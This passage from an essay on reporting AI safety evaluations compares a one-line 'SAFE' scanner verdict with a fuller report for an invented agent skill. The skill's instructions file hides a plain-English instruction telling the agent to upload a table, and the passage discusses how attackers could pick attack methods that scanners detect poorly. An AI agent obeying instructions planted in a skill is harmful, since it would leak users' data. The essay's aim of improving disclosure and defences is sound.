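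These omissions can make a model look less dangerous than it is. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on an easier version of a test of virology laboratory problem-solving, in which each question had a single correct answer. On a harder version that required every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The test's makers published their recommendation to use the harder version only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it. But a reader who saw the equal scores could have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

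Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model outscored them on three of the six tests, and the other three results were too close to show which did better. On one test, the experts had taken a harder version than the model, so the comparison was imperfect.

Reed and colleagues all helped write STREAM, and some of their ratings required judgement. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment before publishing them. All three reports came out before STREAM, so their low scores don't show that companies ignored it. The study also did not test whether readers make better decisions when a report meets more of the criteria.

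*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a checklist for reporting the circumstances of any kind of assessment, including red-teaming, which STREAM does not cover. Current reports describe these circumstances incompletely and inconsistently. According to McCaslin and colleagues, the checklist covers, for example, the assessors' computing resources and access to data, and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. With such a card, a reader could tell whether a red team that found nothing had done extensive work or very little.

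Poor reporting is also common outside safety testing. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 AI models. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so readers had nothing to compare it with. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

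### A fuller report for the table-summarising skill

The table compares a one-line result, worded as in Cisco's *Quick Start*, with a fuller report on the table-summarising skill. The scan details are invented. The last column shows whether experiments support each element. None of those experiments tested scan reports, so even the supported elements rely on analogy.

| Element | One-line result | Fuller report | Support |
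|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | "[OK] SAFE", no findings | Read the instructions file before installing. Two checks not completed. No findings from the rest. | Experiment on breast scans, for leaving out "safe" |
| Examined | not given | Instructions file and two scripts, for known attack patterns | Indirect, from the experiment on headlines |
| Skipped or unreadable | not given | Meaning of the instructions (language model off); one unreadable program file | Indirect, from the experiment on headlines |
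| Detection rates | not given | Known attack methods: 40 of 50. New methods: 10 of 50. Instructions in ordinary English: not measured. Independent test of scanner version 3.1, October 2026 | Doubtful, because people given such rates still misjudged the risk |
| Scan details | not given | Skill version 1.4, scanner version 3.1, balanced policy, 5 December 2026 | Inference |
| Result no longer valid if | not given | Any file changes, or the scanner receives new rules | Inference |
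| Safeguards to keep | not given | Human review, isolation, limited credentials, monitoring | Mostly inference |

The instruction for the agent to upload the table is written in ordinary English in the instructions file. After seeing only the one-line result, the team's colleague has little reason to open that file. Even though the scanner detected nothing, the fuller report would help by pointing the colleague to the file and making clear that the scanner did not analyse its meaning.

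The headline experiment supports the rows about coverage only indirectly, because it tested marks on whole headlines, while the report lists parts of a single skill. Users might still overlook the list or assume that a skipped part was unimportant.

The evidence on reporting detection rates is discouraging. Radiologists in a study by Branch and colleagues overestimated the risk of cancer even when they were given the aid's error rates. The scanner's report could instead calculate the risk for the user, which would be about 2.8% under the earlier example's assumptions about known and new attack methods. But the scanner's developer doesn't know how common malicious skills are in each catalogue, and users could treat such a low figure as another all-clear.

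The fuller report therefore gives counts instead of a single risk figure. Readers can also see from the counts how small a test was. With 10 detections in 50 attempts, the true rate for new methods could plausibly be between 10% and 34%.

Listing safeguards has some support, because the strong warning about the red boxes included an instruction and worked better than the mild one. But that instruction did not reduce misses when cancers were uncommon, so a company should not depend on an instruction like it. The installer could turn isolation on by default and require an administrator to turn it off, which would protect the company even if nobody read the report.

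An automatic rule would need the same information in separate fields. The output could replace "is_safe" with the number of findings, whether the scan was complete, and whether someone still needs to review the skill. A company could then block a skill with an incomplete scan even if there were no findings.

### Length, attackers and vendors' incentives

Long reports may go unread, especially when a team installs dozens of skills. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes concise summaries for AI evaluations, and Reuel and colleagues offer separate views for researchers and other readers. A scan report could similarly show only the headline, the skipped parts and the safeguards at first, and put the rest one click away. But many users will not click, so the first view should include everything that affects the decision to install.

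Users of coding agents rejected fewer dangerous commands as the number of permission requests grew, and they might similarly learn to ignore even a short warning if it is the same after every scan. The headline in the fuller report would change with each scan, which might hold people's attention longer, unless nearly every scan had some gap.

A detailed report can also help attackers. Someone who reads that a scanner detects only 20% of new methods knows to use those methods. Keeping the report secret does little to protect an open-source scanner, because attackers can run it themselves. The risk is greater for evaluations of AI models, where an example of a successful attack could help people misuse the model.

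A report can describe the limits of a test without publishing the attacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, puts a study's limitations and main findings in a public tier, detailed methods in a tier for trusted networks, and a model's specific weaknesses in a private tier (*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*). In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to state a test's purpose, the uses it is meant to inform, and its methods. The UK's AI Security Institute calls the Canadian approach "selective disclosure" because it withholds details such as dangerous datasets and ways around safeguards.

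When a developer has to leave something out, STREAM recommends giving the details to an independent body and publishing a statement from it. Readers could treat that statement as one more clean result. To prevent this, the independent body should state what it saw and whether it repeated any tests.

Vendors have a commercial reason to keep reports vague. If a vendor discloses that its scanner misses four out of five new attacks, the scanner looks worse than a competitor that displays "SAFE", even if the competitor misses more. Reuel and colleagues found some evidence that companies disclose less about their own products than outside parties do. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported results, the developers had filled in none of the fields needed to reproduce them, while the outside parties had filled in 16.6%. Both figures are low, so independent testing alone will not fix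 the problem.

Customers and marketplaces have more power than individual users to make scanners report what they checked. ClawHub, for example, could refuse to display a verdict from any scanner that does not report its coverage. Vendors might respond by listing every conceivable limitation, which would protect them from complaints without telling users what happened in a particular scan. A marketplace could discourage this by requiring scanners to list skipped files and incomplete checks in separate fields for each scan.

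### When nobody knows the detection rate

The row for detection rates is the hardest to fill in honestly. In the tests compared earlier, the rate for Cisco's scanner ranged from 2.5% to 95.1%. A vendor could choose the highest figure and still cite a real test, and an average would hide the differences between the tests.

The report should give the figure from each test, along with the false alarm rate and a short description of the skills tested. A company that reviews enough skills could also plant harmless imitation attacks among them and measure the detection rate with its own settings.

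For new types of attack there may be no figure, and the row should read "not measured". Users might take this to mean there is no known problem, just as some people assume an unmarked headline has passed a check. The tool's report could prevent this by stating what users should do about the gap. For example, if nobody has measured how well a scanner detects malicious instructions in ordinary English, a person should read the instructions in every skill, however few findings the scanner reports.
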